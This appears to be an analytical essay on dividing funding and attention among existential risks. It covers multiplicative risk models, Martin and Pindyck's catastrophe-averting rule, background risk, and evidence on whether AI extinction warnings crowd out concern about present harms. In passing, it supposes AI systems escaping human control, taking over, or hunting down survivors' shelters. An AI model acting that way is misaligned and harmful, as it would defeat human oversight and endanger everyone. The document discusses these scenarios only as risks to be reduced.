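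Yang and Sandberg cite experiments in which small groups did a wide range of tasks, from brainstorming to negotiation. A single factor explained 43 per cent of the differences in performance, and how members interacted mattered more than their individual skill. In another experiment, a market where people bet on future disease rates predicted those rates better than extrapolating from past trends. These results suggest that some ways of organising a group help with many problems. But findings from small groups in a laboratory may not apply to governments in a nuclear crisis, and Yang and Sandberg don't estimate how much a given amount of spending would reduce risk.

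Surviving smaller disasters may also prepare people for larger ones. *Extinction of the human species* argues that a civilisation that avoids nuclear wars and pandemics, or handles them well, will have more resources, better foresight and a greater ability to coordinate if it faces a threat of extinction.

No single defence can cover everything. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which places could best withstand seven kinds of catastrophe, found none that was resilient to all of them. Australia did best across the widest range of scenarios, but even it would need trade and cooperation with other countries. The factors that helped most often, such as isolation, growing enough food and good government, can conflict. An island can close its borders to a virus, for example, but may then run out of imported medicines.

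### Broad work on AI

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argued for broad work within a single cause area. They described four sources of danger: people who use AI maliciously, races between companies or states, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that escape human control. Researchers trying to prevent an existential catastrophe had mostly done targeted work, such as technical research on controlling AI. Hendrycks and colleagues thought it was time to add broad measures such as legal liability, outside audits and international coordination.

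Hendrycks and colleagues argued that the four sources of risk worsen one another. A company in a race might save money on security and let a model leak, and someone could then use it to attack people. In another scenario, researchers under pressure mistake improvements in AI's general abilities for progress on safety. More capable systems then arrive sooner, leaving less time to learn how to control them. They also worried that a society that tolerates the smaller harms of AI will get used to them and drift towards larger ones.

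These scenarios are plausible, but they don't show how strong the links are. If most of the danger comes from a technical failure that would happen even without a race, better liability law may do little to prevent it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that controlling AI needs a greater share of technical effort than the other three problems do. Their argument is only about breadth within AI risk, so someone could accept all of it and still devote nothing to asteroids or climate change.

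### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide defences by the stage at which they act. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start. Response makes it less likely to become global. Resilience makes it less likely that a global catastrophe eventually kills everyone. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

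p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe then leads to extinction.

If c is 0.4, g is 0.2 and e is 0.05, then p is 0.004, or 0.4 per cent. Reducing c by 0.1 lowers p to 0.3 per cent, but reducing g by 0.1 lowers it to 0.2 per cent, because it halves g. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to ask which of the three probabilities they can halve the most times with their money, rather than compare absolute reductions.

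Diminishing returns then favour spreading. Suppose that in each layer the first $10 million halves the probability, the second removes a quarter of what is left, and the third $10 million removes an eighth of what remains after that. A funder who spends $30 million on one layer reduces p from 0.4 per cent to about 0.13 per cent. Spending $10 million on each of the three layers reduces it to 0.05 per cent. A funder with only $10 million should pick one layer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also conclude that spreading tends to be best only for those who can spend a lot, which matches the result of the two-route example.

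Some layers aren't worth funding. A large asteroid that hit the Earth would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, so g is close to 1 and hard to reduce. The money would do more good spent on deflecting asteroids or securing the food supply.

The model also shows why some general defences may be weak against AI. An isolated shelter might save its occupants from a virus that travellers spread around the world. But an AI system trying to kill everyone could anticipate the shelter and look for it. Funders who think most of the danger comes from such systems have less reason to pay for resilience than funders mainly worried about pandemics.

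Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't say how to divide money between different risks, so a funder could follow their recommendation to spread effort across defences while concentrating on one risk. Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for biosecurity proposals covers both preventing engineered biological threats and responding if prevention fails. Its wider biosecurity plan includes respirators, safer buildings, detection systems that work for any pathogen, and rapid development of medicines. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also leave out interactions between layers of defence. Travel restrictions, for example, might slow a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment.

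### Avoiding the choice

When a foundation spends a quarter of its budget on each of four risks, the grants alone don't show whether it compared the risks carefully or just wanted to avoid an argument among its staff.

Karnofsky's essay is open to this suspicion. He acknowledged that Open Philanthropy hadn't thoroughly considered which worldviews it found most compelling or how to weigh them. He also listed benefits such as higher morale, easier recruitment and a clearer public image, which could justify keeping a cause that did little good. But Open Philanthropy then had enough money for every grant that met its standards, so it lost little by postponing the choice. It has less excuse now that, according to Berger, some budget decisions mean taking money from one worldview or fund to give to another.

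In the two-route example, a foundation with 100 units loses less than 1 per cent of the possible good by splitting them equally. If it had only 10 units, and one route were a hundred times as good as the other, an equal split would lose more than 40 per cent. Refusing to choose therefore loses the largest share of the possible good when small funders face very unequal options. Funders of any size can respond to the criticism that they are refusing to choose by publishing the share they give to each cause, their reasons, and what would persuade them to change it.

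There is also reason to doubt a claimed overlap between causes when it lets someone keep working on the cause they already favoured. Suppose someone has campaigned for nuclear disarmament for twenty years, becomes convinced that AI is the greatest danger, and then concludes that nuclear disarmament is the best way to reduce AI risk. The conclusion could be true, because a less hostile world might make agreements on AI easier. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best project for one purpose were also the best for another. People in effective altruism call this "suspicious convergence".

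The same suspicion applies to a funder whose new theory of connected risks happens to justify every programme it already runs, and to the hope that whatever reduces today's harms from AI is also the best protection against losing control of it.

Some defences clearly work against more than one risk. A system that detects any unfamiliar pathogen in sewage works whether the pathogen came from a bat or a laboratory. The disarmament campaigner would need to explain just as clearly how fewer warheads would make AI safer, and estimate how much safer for each dollar spent. It would also help to ask whether people who had only ever worked on AI risk would choose disarmament.

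## How the value of reducing one risk depends on the others

Suppose the foundation's staff know exactly how much a project would reduce the risk of an engineered pandemic. They still can't say how much good it would do, because that depends on the other risks. The people it saved might die in an AI catastrophe anyway. If the project were very expensive, paying for it might leave too little money to prevent a nuclear war. The project might also make war less likely, in which case its effect on pandemics would be only part of its value.

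Background risk, meaning the other dangers that remain while someone works on a given one, makes prevention more valuable in one well-known economic model and less valuable in two more recent ones.

### Paying for everything out of one budget

Economists usually advise governments to carry out any project whose benefits exceed its costs. Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that this advice can fail when the projects are large enough to change how rich everyone is.

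They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by willingness to pay, the largest share of consumption that society would give up permanently to eliminate the danger. The cost is the share society would actually have to give up, as a permanent tax. The usual advice is to avert the catastrophe if willingness to pay exceeds the tax.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly strike at a future date unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption from that date. Welfare is −1/C, where C is consumption, so a loss does more harm when people are already poor. A fall in consumption from 1 to 1/2 lowers welfare by 1, and a fall from 1/2 to 1/4 lowers it by 2.

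If society faced only one of these two catastrophes, it would give up as much as 33 per cent of its consumption to avert it. If it faced both, it would give up as much as 40 per cent to avert just one, because people would expect to be poorer and a further loss would hurt them more. But it would give up only as much as 60 per cent to avert both, because each extra sacrifice hurts more than the one before.

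Now suppose that averting either catastrophe costs 35 per cent. Each project passes the usual test, since 40 is more than 35. Yet total welfare is −5 if society does nothing, −4.62 if it averts one catastrophe and −4.73 if it averts both, so it should avert exactly one.

Martin and Pindyck's general rule is that benefits add but costs multiply. For a catastrophe with willingness to pay w and cost τ, they define

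B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

B and K are the benefit and cost in units of welfare. The number η measures risk aversion, or how sharply the value of an extra dollar rises as people get poorer. Society should choose the set of catastrophes that gives the highest score on

(1 + sum of the Bs) ÷ (product of the (1 + K)s)

Doing nothing scores 1.

Suppose society has already decided to avert catastrophe 1. Averting catastrophe 2 as well improves the score only if 1 + B₁ + B₂ is greater than (1 + B₁)(1 + K₂), which simplifies to

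B₂/K₂ > 1 + B₁

The decision about catastrophe 1 raises the benefit needed to justify averting catastrophe 2, even if the two are otherwise unrelated. The more valuable it is to avert catastrophe 1, the greater that required benefit.

### Why picking the best project first can go wrong

A natural way to use a ranking is to take the best project, then the next best, and continue until nothing else is worth adding. Martin and Pindyck give a case with three catastrophes in which this fails. The first has a B of 1 and a K of 0.5. The second and third each have a B of 0.6 and a K of 0.25. The formula gives these scores:

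| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Second only | 1.28 |
| First only | 1.33 |
| First, second and third | 1.37 |
| First and second | 1.39 |
| Second and third | 1.41 |

If society could avert only one of the three catastrophes, it should choose the first. But the best plan is to avert the other two and not the first. A government that started with the first would add one of the others, find that adding the last made things worse, and stop at 1.39.

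This is a problem for anyone who works down a ranked list, though part of the problem comes from how the list is ranked. The first catastrophe is at the top because averting it does the most good overall, but it has the lowest ratio of benefit to cost, at 2, compared with 2.4 for each of the others. A government that ranked by ratio would avert the second and third. Averting those two raises the ratio needed to justify averting the first to 2.2, so the government would correctly stop there.

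The ratio of B to K can also mislead if society must avert a catastrophe completely or not at all. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, one catastrophe has a B of 8 and a K of 0.4, a ratio of 20, and the other has a B of 36 and a K of 4, a ratio of 9. Averting only the second scores 7.4. Averting only the first scores 6.4, and so does averting both.

Most real precautions can be taken in degrees, which helps the case for ranking. Martin and Pindyck consider a version in which society can buy any amount of protection, and cutting a risk in two steps costs the same as cutting it in one. The best plan then ranks catastrophes by B ÷ log(1 + K). Society fully averts everything above a cut-off, ignores everything below it, and normally leaves at most one catastrophe partly averted. In the three-catastrophe case, it would avert the second and third and remove about 27 per cent of the first,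 for a score of 1.42. Although the ranking doesn't depend on what else society does, the cut-off depends on everything above it.

### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck also tried their rule on seven real dangers. They assumed, for example, that a pandemic as deadly as the 1918 flu has about a 20 per cent chance of occurring in any decade, and that preventing it would cost 2 per cent of consumption. They had plenty of data on floods, storms and earthquakes, but for terrorism they had to rely on a few people's guesses. They describe the numbers as largely illustrative.

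| Catastrophe | Cost of averting it | Willingness to pay, η = 2 | Avert? | Willingness to pay, η = 4 | Avert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very deadly virus | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
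| Earthquakes | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

All seven catastrophes pass the usual test at both levels of risk aversion, but the best plan averts only five of them at the lower level and four at the higher. When η = 4, the amounts society would pay to avert each catastrophe separately add up to 91 per cent of consumption, but it would pay only 44 per cent to avert all seven together.

Martin and Pindyck assumed that a climate catastrophe would be rare but would reduce total consumption by a fifth, while bioterrorism would be ten times as frequent and reduce it by 3 per cent. Climate change moves above bioterrorism in the ranking as risk aversion rises, because a more risk-averse society gives extra weight to the severe loss. Two governments could therefore agree on every probability and loss and still disagree about which danger to deal with.

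### Where the usual rule returns

The hurdle is negligible if the projects are few and small compared with the whole economy. It disappears if η equals 1 (logarithmic utility), because halving someone's consumption then reduces their welfare by the same amount however rich they are. It also disappears if both the catastrophes and the taxes change the growth rate of consumption instead of its level, but Martin and Pindyck consider that a much less reasonable way to describe their effects.

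Many small projects can still be large in total. Suppose society faces many minor catastrophes and would pay 2 per cent of consumption to avert each one, while the actual cost of averting each is 1.5 per cent. It should avert 17 of them if η is 2 and only 6 if η is 4.

None of this matters much for the foundation with four risks, because its $100 million is roughly a millionth of what the world produces in a year, too little to change how much anyone else can afford. The foundation still has to choose between projects because its own money is limited, but it can do so with the ordinary comparison of marginal values. Martin and Pindyck's result is a warning to governments that might spend several per cent of national income on prevention and assess each programme in a separate department.

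Their model also leaves out the worst outcomes. Every catastrophe in it has survivors who go on consuming, paying taxes and facing the next catastrophe. Martin and Pindyck set aside nuclear war and asteroid impacts, and don't consider AI.

### Surviving every risk

Extinction from any cause is enough to end humanity's future, so humanity has to survive all the risks. If they are independent, its chance of doing so is

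S = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where each p is the chance that one risk causes extinction. An action that reduces one of these chances from p to p − e changes only one of the brackets. It therefore multiplies the whole chance of survival by

(1 − p + e) ÷ (1 − p) = 1 + e ÷ (1 − p)

The best action has the highest value of e ÷ (1 − p). A funder who compared only e, the size of each reduction, would miss that dividing by 1 − p favours work on large risks.

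Suppose that AI and pandemics are the only risks. A project that cuts pandemic risk by one percentage point makes a difference only if AI doesn't kill everyone. The project therefore adds 0.9 points to humanity's chance of survival if AI risk is 10 per cent, but only 0.1 points if AI risk is 90 per cent.

The table compares that project with one that cuts AI risk by one point, if pandemic risk starts at 3 per cent.

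| AI risk | Survival gained from a 1-point cut in pandemic risk | Survival gained from a 1-point cut in AI risk | Advantage of the AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 points | 0.97 points | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 0.50 points | 0.97 points | 1.9 times |
| 90% | 0.10 points | 0.97 points | 9.7 times |
| 99% | 0.01 points | 0.97 points | 97 times |

The advantage is small unless AI risk is very high. On Ord's figures for AI and pandemics, it is about 7 per cent, far less than his threefold margin of error.

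Elga, Zhu and Griffiths have studied how people divide resources among several risks. In an online discussion of that work, Elga gave an example in which humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving one risk, and a small cut in that risk does about 24 per cent more good than an equal cut in another risk. Elga agreed that the difference is modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90 per cent.

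The formula also affects how the world should divide its effort. *A critique of The Precipice* quotes Ord's rule that, if the risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which are more tractable, each should get resources "in proportion to its contribution to total risk". On his figures, about 60 per cent would go to AI and 20 per cent to pandemics.

If the same effort removes the same fraction of any risk, the gain in the chance of survival from reducing each risk depends on the odds of that catastrophe, p ÷ (1 − p), rather than its probability. With Ord's numbers this makes little difference, since the odds of an AI catastrophe are 3.2 times those of the other risk and its probability is 3 times as high. But if the two probabilities were 90 and 30 per cent, the odds of the larger risk would be 21 times those of the smaller.

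Removing one risk makes it more valuable to remove the next, because more people will be alive to benefit. Suppose AI risk and pandemic risk are both 50 per cent, so that humanity has a 25 per cent chance of surviving both. Eliminating either one raises that chance by 25 percentage points, and then eliminating the other raises it by another 50. In Martin and Pindyck's model, by contrast, averting one catastrophe is a reason to be more reluctant to avert the next, because people have already paid for the first.

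The survival formula counts only whether humanity survives to the end of the period. If a project prevents a pandemic in 2030 and AI kills everyone in 2040, the formula assigns no value to the ten years of life that the project gave billions of people.

It also assumes that the risks are independent. Suppose the world is equally likely to be badly run, with a 90 per cent AI risk, or well run, with a 10 per cent AI risk. A project that cuts pandemic risk by one percentage point in both worlds raises the chance of survival by 0.5 points on average. If it instead cuts pandemic risk by two points in the badly run world and does nothing in the other, the average cut is the same, but the chance of survival rises by only 0.1 points. Pandemic work is worth less if it mostly helps in worlds where AI is likely to kill everyone.

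### Removing a shared cause

A badly run world is one example of a risk factor, and great-power war is another.

Suppose there are three independent risks of 10, 3 and 0.1 per cent, and that one risk factor supplies a tenth of each, the share Ord guessed for great-power war. Removing the factor has these effects:

| Risk | Before | After | Survival gained from this change alone |
|---|---|---|---|
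| Largest | 10% | 9% | 0.97 points |
| Middle | 3% | 2.7% | 0.27 points |
| Smallest | 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.01 points |
| All three together | | | 1.25 points |

Removing the shared factor does 14 times as much good as completely eliminating the smallest risk, which would add only about 0.09 points.

But more than three-quarters of the gain comes from lowering the largest risk. A specialist who cared only about that risk, and understood how the factor affects it, would therefore count most of the benefit, while someone working only on the smallest risk would count almost none. If the largest risk is AI, a campaigner who thinks only about AI already has most of the reason to care about great-power war.

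The result would be different if no risk dominated. Suppose humanity has the same overall chance of survival but faces five equal risks of about 2.7 per cent each. A project that cuts each risk by a tenth would raise the chance of survival by about 1.2 percentage points, much as before, but a specialist who counted only one of the risks would see a gain of only 0.24 points. All five specialists might therefore turn down a project whose combined benefit justified funding it.

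The factor may also contribute more to some risks than to others. If it accounted for half of both the middle and smallest risks and none of the largest, removing it would add about 1.4 points, more than in the original case. But a campaigner concerned only with the largest risk would see no benefit.

No foundation can remove great-power war. In the original case, a project that weakened the factor by 1 per cent would raise the chance of survival by about 0.0125 percentage points. A targeted project could match that by cutting the largest risk from 10 to about 9.987 per cent. Determining which project is cheaper would require cost estimates for both.

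Reducing one risk can also increase another. A measure that cut the middle risk by 0.3 points but added 0.3 points to the largest would slightly reduce humanity's overall chance of survival. AI surveillance introduced to prevent pandemics could have this kind of effect.

Martin and Pindyck's model can handle measures that work against several catastrophes by treating those catastrophes as one. They assumed that preventing nuclear terrorism and preventing bioterrorism would each cost 3 per cent of consumption, partly for surveillance and intelligence. Suppose one programme costing 4 per cent could prevent both. With η = 4, society should pay for that joint programme, even though bioterrorism was not worth preventing when each threat needed its own programme.

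### Whether other dangers make prevention more or less worthwhile

In Martin and Pindyck's example, the risk of a second catastrophe raised willingness to pay from 33 to 40 per cent. In their model, background risk leaves people with less to lose but makes each remaining dollar matter more. The second effect is stronger whenever η is greater than 1.

When the background risk is extinction, nobody is left to value the remaining dollars. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that this can greatly reduce the value of prevention. His paper *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) re-examines a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They imagined spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological extinction by 1 per cent of its current level, and assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years with ten billion people.

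In one version of the estimate, the programme cost $18 to $50 for each year of life it was expected to save. Thorstad added the risk of extinction from all causes. The cost hardly changed when that risk was 1 per cent a century, but at 20 per cent it rose to $7,100 to $20,000, because humanity could then expect to last only about four more centuries. It rose further, to $35,000 to $100,000, if the programme reduced biological risk only in the present century. For comparison, Thorstad puts the best global health charities at about $100 per year of life.

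The result combines a high estimate of total risk with a very low estimate of biological risk, between 0.005 and 0.014 per cent a century. Someone who accepts Ord's total of 1 in 6 would probably also accept his 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. With those figures, Thorstad's formulas give a cost of about $21 per year of life if the programme lowers the risk permanently, and $125 if it lowers it for one century. At those costs, biosecurity is roughly competitive with the best health charities, even with high background risk.

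Background risk of this kind also has little effect on how extinction risks rank against each other, because a shorter expected future reduces the value of preventing extinction by AI, a virus or an asteroid in the same proportion. It does make preventing any of them less valuable compared with work that helps people soon, such as handing out bednets, or with protection against disasters that humanity would survive.

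Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) sets out a simpler version. If every century has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth fv, whatever r is. Halving the risk is worth half a century's value, whether the risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent. But if people can remove only a fixed number of percentage points, their work is less valuable when the risk is high. Taking one point off a risk of 20 per cent is worth a twentieth of a century's value, compared with half a century's value for a risk of 2 per cent.

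All this assumes that the risk stays high for ever. Thorstad accepts that prevention could be enormously valuable if humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which the risk falls to a very low level. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same reduction is worth only a tenth of a century.

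He compares this with a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend, followed by a long and happy life. That person should do almost anything to survive the weekend. Someone who faces the same danger every day for a year will almost certainly die and might do better to enjoy the time left.

In an online discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord agreed that reducing the risk in one century is less valuable if the risk is high in every century. He had said much the same in *The Precipice*. But he thought it was more contentious to assume that risk would stay high than to assume a future of a million years. The nautilus and its relatives have survived for about 500 million years, so even a 1 in 400 chance that humanity will last as long gives an expected future of more than a million years.

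Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far, because the technologies behind today's danger will probably be followed by more powerful ones. He leaves aside the argument that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. This would matter a great deal for a ranking, because making AI go well would then both prevent an extinction and lengthen the future that follows, making AI work more valuable relative to work on the other risks.

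### Impatience in the face of extinction

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at impatience. People have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. To a selfish person, it doesn't matter whether they would die alone or along with everyone else. People who care about their descendants can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, who will enjoy what they leave behind, but this doesn't help if humanity goes extinct.

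If the chance of extinction each year is M, the population is constant, and parents care about their descendants as much as themselves, a benefit t years away is worth (1 − M)^t times as much as the same benefit today. A benefit 30 years away is therefore worth 97 per cent as much if the risk is 0.1 per cent a year, and 74 per cent as much if the risk is 1 per cent.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to think extinction is more likely will be less willing to invest in preventing it, which would make it more likely still. They see this as one reason governments spend so little on climate change, pandemics and AI risk, though they also think many politicians act as if the risk were zero.

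The size of the effect depends on the forecast. Ord's 1 in 6 for a century is about 0.2 per cent a year, which would add little to the 5 per cent discount rate common in economic models. Christiano's September figure of 15 per cent for an AI takeover within three years is about 5 per cent a year. If a takeover meant extinction, someone who believed that figure would roughly double their discount rate while the danger lasted.

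Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk. People can support such a measure and become more patient at the same time. Their model derives how people discount the future but doesn't include a choice about how much to spend on prevention, so it can't show how often the exception applies.

If the risk of extinction is constant at 1 per cent a year, humanity can expect about 100 more years, and permanently cutting the risk by a tenth adds about 11. If the risk is 0.1 per cent a year, humanity can expect 1,000 years, and the same proportional cut adds 111. The gain in years is a tenth as large in the more dangerous world, but it is 11 per cent of the expected future in both. This simple calculation suggests that a society deciding what share of its consumption to give up would have about as much reason to act in either world. The paradoxical claim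 that greater danger weakens the case for reducing a risk is more convincing for precautions that take decades to work, such as a long research programme, because extinction might come before they are ready.

These models therefore differ mostly in what they assume the other dangers would do. Suppose the foundation is considering grain reserves. The reserves are more valuable if there might be a nuclear war that would leave billions of hungry survivors, and less valuable if there might be an AI takeover that would kill everyone. A single figure for background risk combines both kinds of danger, so the staff also need to know how much of the risk would leave survivors.

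### Scoring projects instead of risks

The foundation's staff could deal with most of these problems by estimating how much each project would change humanity's overall chance of survival. In an invented example, the only two risks are AI and pandemics, and pandemic risk starts at 3 per cent. An AI project cuts AI risk by 0.3 percentage points, and a pandemic project cuts pandemic risk by 0.4 points. A third project, which reduces hostility between governments, cuts AI risk by 0.25 points and pandemic risk by 0.15 points. All three cost the same.

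| Project | Survival gained if AI risk is 10% | If AI risk is 50% | If AI risk is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.29 points | 0.29 points | 0.29 points |
| Pandemics | 0.36 points | 0.20 points | 0.04 points |
| Government relations | 0.38 points | 0.32 points | 0.26 points |

If the staff made a separate list for each risk, the government relations project would come second on both and might never get funding, even though it does the most good when AI risk is 10 or 50 per cent. At 90 per cent, its effect on pandemics has very little value, and the AI project does more good.

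The staff would still produce a ranking, but of projects by their total effect, and they would have to estimate all the risks together. They would also need a separate measure for disasters that humanity would survive, since the chance of survival doesn't reflect the benefit of preventing those. If one risk changed a lot, they would have to recalculate the scores. For example, if AI risk fell from 90 to 10 per cent, the pandemic project would become nine times as valuable, even though nothing about pandemics had changed.

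## Whether attention to one risk takes attention from others

Crowding out is the loss of attention, money or people from one problem because another receives more. A foundation could calculate exactly how much an AI project raises humanity's chance of survival and still overlook the project's effect on other people's work. If publicity for the project draws donors, journalists and politicians away from pandemics, the project is worth less than the foundation calculated.

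The dispute over crowding out is now mostly about AI. Critics say warnings that AI could cause human extinction distract from harms it already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. In 2023 the AI researcher Blake Richards and three co-authors argued that making extinction from AI a global priority would probably also distract from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

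### What would count as crowding out

Warnings about one risk take attention from another if the other would have received more attention without them. A rise or fall in coverage can't show this by itself. Suppose newspapers published 100 stories about biased AI last year and 150 this year, after a burst of extinction warnings. If they would otherwise have published 180, the warnings crowded out 30 stories even though coverage grew, but if they would otherwise have published 120, the warnings added 30.

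Attention to one risk could also take attention from others in some settings but not all. People can worry about several things at once, but a front page has room for only a few stories and a parliament has time for only so many bills. A foundation's budget may be fixed this year, but a frightening new problem can bring in donors who gave nothing before. Extinction warnings might draw attention away from football or celebrity gossip rather than from another danger.

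In an interview in September 2023, Richards said that politicians remember only a few items from any discussion, and he guaranteed that extinction would be one of them. It would then take a place that could have gone to a warning that current models are biased and shouldn't be used in mortgage calculations. He objected to treating extinction from AI as a global priority on the scale of climate change, but not to researching it or funding that research.

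His argument depends on total attention staying fixed, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an adviser lists nine present harms from AI, including mortgage bias, and the minister remembers three things from the meeting. If all nine are equally memorable, the minister has a 33 per cent chance of remembering mortgage bias. Now the adviser adds extinction, which the minister is certain to remember. That leaves two places for the nine harms, and the chance for mortgage bias falls to 22 per cent. But if the minister is alarmed enough to hold a second meeting and remembers six things altogether, the chance rises to 56 per cent.

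An extinction warning takes no attention from other risks overall if it makes room on politicians' agenda for just one more item. So Richards is right if the time politicians give to AI is fixed, and wrong if extinction warnings increase that time enough.

### Experiments on individual concern

The best evidence about individuals comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

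One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their content would differ between groups. Respondents then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

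The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. The adjusted P value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of comparisons. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
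| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

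The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm are increases, but only one of those increases is statistically significant. Respondents also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which only just missed significance. It suggests that after reading about extinction, people thought bias or misinformation would matter less if it happened. The larger June experiment didn't reproduce the fall, and its result is precise enough to make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely, so the two results are hard to reconcile. Half the May sample was British, and each person in May rated one statement of each kind, while people in June rated them all. Either difference might explain the gap, or the May result might be due to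 chance.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from these experiments that the distraction claim isn't true. Hoes said more carefully in a University of Zurich press release that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Her version is closer to what the experiments can support, because reading five headlines once is very different from months of news coverage. The ratings also can't show whether one danger has displaced another from people's attention, since a respondent can give every danger ten out of ten. Richards's minister might rate mortgage bias as highly as before and still forget to mention it.

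### What happened to climate change during Covid-19

Psychologists have proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that when they worry more about one threat they worry less about others. The Covid-19 pandemic was a much larger test of this idea than any set of headlines. If the idea is right, the pandemic should have reduced concern about climate change.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed 2,777 British residents in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was hardly changed. On the fourth, about the danger to respondents and their families, the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Even in the 2020 survey, 55 per cent called climate change the bigger threat to the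 world's future, and 33 per cent chose Covid-19.

Evensen and colleagues also found that attention to climate change fell on Twitter. In a sample of about 124 million British tweets, the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020. Tweets containing "covid" made up only about 1.5 per cent of the total. If they had displaced all other subjects in proportion, the climate share would have fallen only to about 0.143 per cent. But limited attention may not explain the whole fall, because there had been mass climate protests in 2019 and lockdowns left campaigners with far fewer events to tweet about.

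Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that as attention to Covid-19 and worry about it rose in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell but worry about climate change did not. Worry about the two tended to rise together, only partly because people saw them as related. Sisco and colleagues concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

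Other evidence suggests that attention to one risk can take attention from another. Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022) quotes a study of tweets from 2019 to 2021, in which those about climate change expressed less fear and anger as Covid-19 cases and deaths rose. This could mean that people worried less about climate change, or that the most worried people were tweeting about something else. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of stress among young people, calls the evidence mixed and cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

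A loss of attention could matter even if worry holds steady at first. The psychologist Leaf Van Boven and his colleagues found that briefly directing people's attention to an environmental risk made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing (CU Boulder, 2020). He suggested that the reverse also holds, so a risk that drops out of the news might seem less dangerous over time. The British survey didn't find this effect after three months of lockdown, but it could take longer to appear.

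Concern about climate change may also be unusually hard to displace. Earlier research found that it fell after the 2008 recession, but Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has since become a permanent worry for many people. Most people have had much less time to form a view about biased algorithms, so their concern about them might be easier to displace.

### Newspapers, a resignation and the public's priorities

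If attention is scarcer than worry, signs of one risk crowding out another should be easier to find in the media than in surveys of concern. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied how the Swedish debate changed, using 74 opinion pieces about AI published in leading newspapers up to October 2023. They classified 31 as mainly about short-term risks, 11 as mainly about long-term or existential risks and 32 as about neither. Politicians wrote none of the 11 pieces on long-term risks. Articles on short-term risks increased the most after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while extinction warnings were becoming more prominent abroad.

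A warning about one risk might even draw attention to others. On 18 February 2023, *Göteborgs-Posten* ran an article accusing leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette with humanity's future. Six days later, the newspaper published one whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". If the second article was a reply to the first, the extinction warning prompted its critics to write about present harms.

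Still, 74 opinion pieces from one country can't show how many articles on present harms editors would have published without the extinction debate. They are also weak evidence about ordinary news, where reporters and editors choose the subjects.

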